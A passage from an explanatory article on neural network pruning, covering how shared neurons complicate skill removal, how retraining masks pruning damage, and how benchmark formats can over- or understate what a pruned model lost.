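Removing one skill without damaging another can be impossible when they share neurons. Suppose two skills are each spread evenly over 100 neurons and share 60 of them. Removing the 40 neurons that only the unwanted skill uses leaves 60% of its signal, which a little training may be able to amplify. Removing the shared neurons would damage the skill worth keeping.

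Michaud and colleagues had more success when they reorganized the network before pruning it. They trained it on the wanted skill with a penalty on the combined length of each neuron's weights, which pushes whole neurons toward zero rather than scattered individual weights. They could then prune more aggressively, and they couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

### What retraining hides

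Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. The loss rose quickly as they removed neurons, but a little further training brought it back down. After a moderate amount of this training, models with randomly chosen components removed did about as well as models with the lowest-scoring components removed.

Siam and colleagues found that removing selected neurons clearly worked better than removing random ones, but they compared the two before any retraining. The two results are compatible because the choice of neurons can matter a great deal immediately after pruning and hardly at all once the remaining neurons have adapted. If a model recovers equally well from losing random neurons, its recovery from losing selected ones doesn't show that those neurons were spare.

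Retraining doesn't always restore all the lost accuracy. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, it raised the AIME score from 2.2% to 41.7%, well below the original 61.4%. The version that began at 25.7% reached 48.5%. Siam and colleagues' smaller coding model scored slightly higher when finetuned after 15% pruning (51.2%) than after 5% (48.8%), so accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of how much the pruning removed.

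### What "no loss in accuracy" establishes

An accuracy score depends on the format of the questions. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it the same questions in two formats, one requiring a written answer and the other a choice from four options. Among questions the model had answered correctly in both formats before pruning, it could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of those in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

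In those cases the model still retained some knowledge of the answer. It typically ranked the correct first token third or fourth instead of first. When Wen and colleagues let the pruned model try each of a smaller set of questions ten times, at least one answer was correct for 56.3% of them, almost the same as the 57.0% before pruning. Its single most likely answer was correct for only 37.8%, down from 46.9%. A multiple-choice test would not detect most of this damage, while a test that accepted only the model's first answer could wrongly suggest that the model had lost the knowledge.

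Some test scores rise as pruning makes a model worse. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), pruning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 56.1% to 25.9%, which is about chance level. Its score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, rose from 39.2% to 45.7%. That version is scored on the probability a model assigns to true options, so a damaged model can score higher by spreading its probability more evenly, without getting better at distinguishing true options from false ones.

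When a pruned network keeps its accuracy on a test without retraining, the removed neurons, as a group, weren't needed to get that many answers right. This is useful to know if the network will only be used on similar questions in the same format. But some individual answers may have changed, and the network may still need those neurons for harder problems, other languages or rare inputs.
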